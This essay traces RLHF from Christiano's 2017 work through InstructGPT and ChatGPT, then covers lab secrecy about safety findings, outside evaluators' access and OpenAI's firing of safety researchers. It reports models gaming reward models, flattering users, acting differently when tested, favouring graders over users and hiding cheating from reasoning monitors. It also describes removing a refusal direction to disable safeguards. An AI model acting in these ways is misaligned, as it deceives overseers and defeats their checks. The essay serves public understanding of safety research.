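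In June 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind published a way to train a program from human judgments. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the program at work, asked which clip was better, and trained a separate network to predict the answers. Those predictions served as the program's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

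OpenAI later applied the method to text, first for writing summaries and then, in early 2022, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to the same request, people ranked them, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on further requests. The reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

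In the second step, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. If they prefer it more often than that, training moves the two scores further apart. The third step also penalises the language model for drifting too far from the version the first step produced. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the language model can otherwise find odd answers that score well but that people dislike.

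People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks based on a supplied text. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

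The method served the purpose of safety research by making the model do what people asked, and it also made the model much easier to sell. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in almost the same way and released it in November 2022. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) summarizes the critics' argument that a method intended for alignment made chatbots possible, chatbots made the labs profitable, and the profits paid for more capabilities research.

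Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder alignment problems until they have tried the simple solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. He also thought RLHF had mattered little to the companies' income up to then. He argued that its first step, training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well on its own, and that other people would have developed the rest as it became more valuable. In his view, holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress would have been more sudden once they found out.

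The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Better prompts alone accounted for some of the gain over GPT-3, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but people still clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with those prompts. His argument that others would have built similar models anyway is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic had trained a similar assistant months before ChatGPT came out. But this was hardly an independent discovery, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and one of them, Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2017 paper.

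Christiano was mainly defending the decision to do the research, which was separate from the decision to publish it. OpenAI could still have built ChatGPT if it had kept the method secret. Rivals would have started later, but they would have seen the product and known that something worked, as they did with o1. Publication therefore probably saved rivals months. Training on human judgements was one of the ideas that Cottier and colleagues traced from OpenAI into the largest models of 2023.

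Publication also let other researchers find the method's faults. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. Training on such choices can teach a model to flatter. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, so people don't have to label harmful ones. Both projects built on the published method. Publishing it probably helped capabilities more in the first year or two, because companies could sell the result at once. The safety benefits took longer and are harder to measure.

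### What safety researchers need from the companies

For much safety research, people outside the company must be able to examine the model as well as read the paper. Customers who use the model through an API usually see only its finished answers.

In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has worked with OpenAI on similar questions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the results, including evidence that models behave differently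 when they know they are being tested, and that a model can come to favour its grader's wishes over its users' as reinforcement learning goes on. Other labs can now look for this problem in their own training.

Researchers need open weights to study the inside of a model without a company's permission. In 2023 the volunteer group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models with copies saved throughout training, so that others could study how abilities develop. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of tools that break the internal activity of its open Gemma 2 models into more interpretable pieces. The same year, a group led by Andy Arditi examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusing a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they removed that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing. The finding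 explained why safety training is fragile and gave anyone with the weights a way to undo it that takes little compute.

Publishing warnings about training mistakes is the clearest case of openness helping safety while giving little to a rival's capabilities team. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. That July more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

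Google's account of its accidental penalty, published in October 2026, confirmed the danger in a leading commercial model. The model was hiding a much larger share of its shortcuts, so the 61% fall in openly discussed ones could have been mistaken for success. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's warning had not prevented the mistake, because the penalty was accidental, but it made the result easier to recognise.

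### Safety findings that stay inside

*On closed-door AI safety research*, written by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gathers accounts from current and former lab staff. It expresses confidence that the leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

Accounts differ on how freely labs published safety research, especially at OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and help with bioweapons, and that most of this work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company did publish most of its work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but added that an average colleague might feel more pressure not to. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled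 resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

Two Anthropic researchers gave a more favourable account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the time it took to write. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers can also delay safety work.

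These are the recollections of a handful of people, and ordinary reasons could explain much of what they describe. Writing a paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have, and many improvements to a safety system are too small or too specific to interest a journal or conference. Some results are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a released model's safeguards. Some people also worry that training models on descriptions of misbehaving AI may make them more likely to misbehave.

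But a company also has selfish reasons to withhold safety work. It could advertise itself as the only safe lab, or get ahead of its rivals if regulation tightens. It might also prefer not to reveal a safeguard that it considers too expensive to use. The essay compares AI labs with makers of self-driving cars, whose staff told researchers in a 2025 study that they regarded safety knowledge from crash data as a competitive advantage. Carmakers can't sell a driverless car until they convince regulators it is safe, so safety is worth more to them commercially than it has been to AI companies. The comparison suggests how AI labs might behave under stricter rules, but is weaker evidence of how they behave now.

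Secrecy may well delay safety research more than capabilities research. Rivals saw what o1 could do and went looking for the method. They learn much less about safety work from a product, because users don't see the test that exposed a hidden flaw or the training run that the company abandoned. Rivals may not know there is anything to look for, and fewer people are looking. Some of the knowledge spreads through conversation. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally", but this mostly helps labs whose staff know one another.

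Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have set up one formal channel for sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. They signed the agreement in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. The public description does not mention sharing methods for dealing with these problems, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is.

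### What outside evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". In negotiations, however, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that people working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. One person with experience of the labs told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

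On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

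Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's terms allowed it to disclose this, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

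Evidence that AI is speeding up a lab's research is among the most important safety findings a lab can have, since it bears on how soon people might lose track of the research process. But a rival could use the details to speed up its own research. Anthropic's reason for the redactions fits its long-standing policy of holding back capabilities research, and it would equally suit a company protecting its lead.

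METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The numbers hardly differ, but the public version left out the uncertainty about whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two.

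OpenAI's terms are narrower in some ways. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out Transluce's conditions. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a reward. They accept no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI sees the report before release and may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

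That last rule covers some of the most important models, since the leading labs' strongest systems are often unreleased. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

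Confidential access helps a regulator or a board decide whether to trust a company, but it does much less for other safety researchers, who need evidence they can check and build on. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. While the methods are this immature, a verdict without the supporting evidence does little to help others improve them.

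### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the July 2025 joint warning about models' reasoning. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

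The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how, not whether, to communicate with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

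Outsiders can't settle this, because the messages to METR and OpenAI's investigation are both private. The two accounts may describe the same events, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals may also discourage uninvolved staff from talking to outsiders, because people who can't tell what they are allowed to share have good reason to say less.

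The agreements announced in November set clearer limits on contact between OpenAI employees and outside evaluators. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because they show evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.
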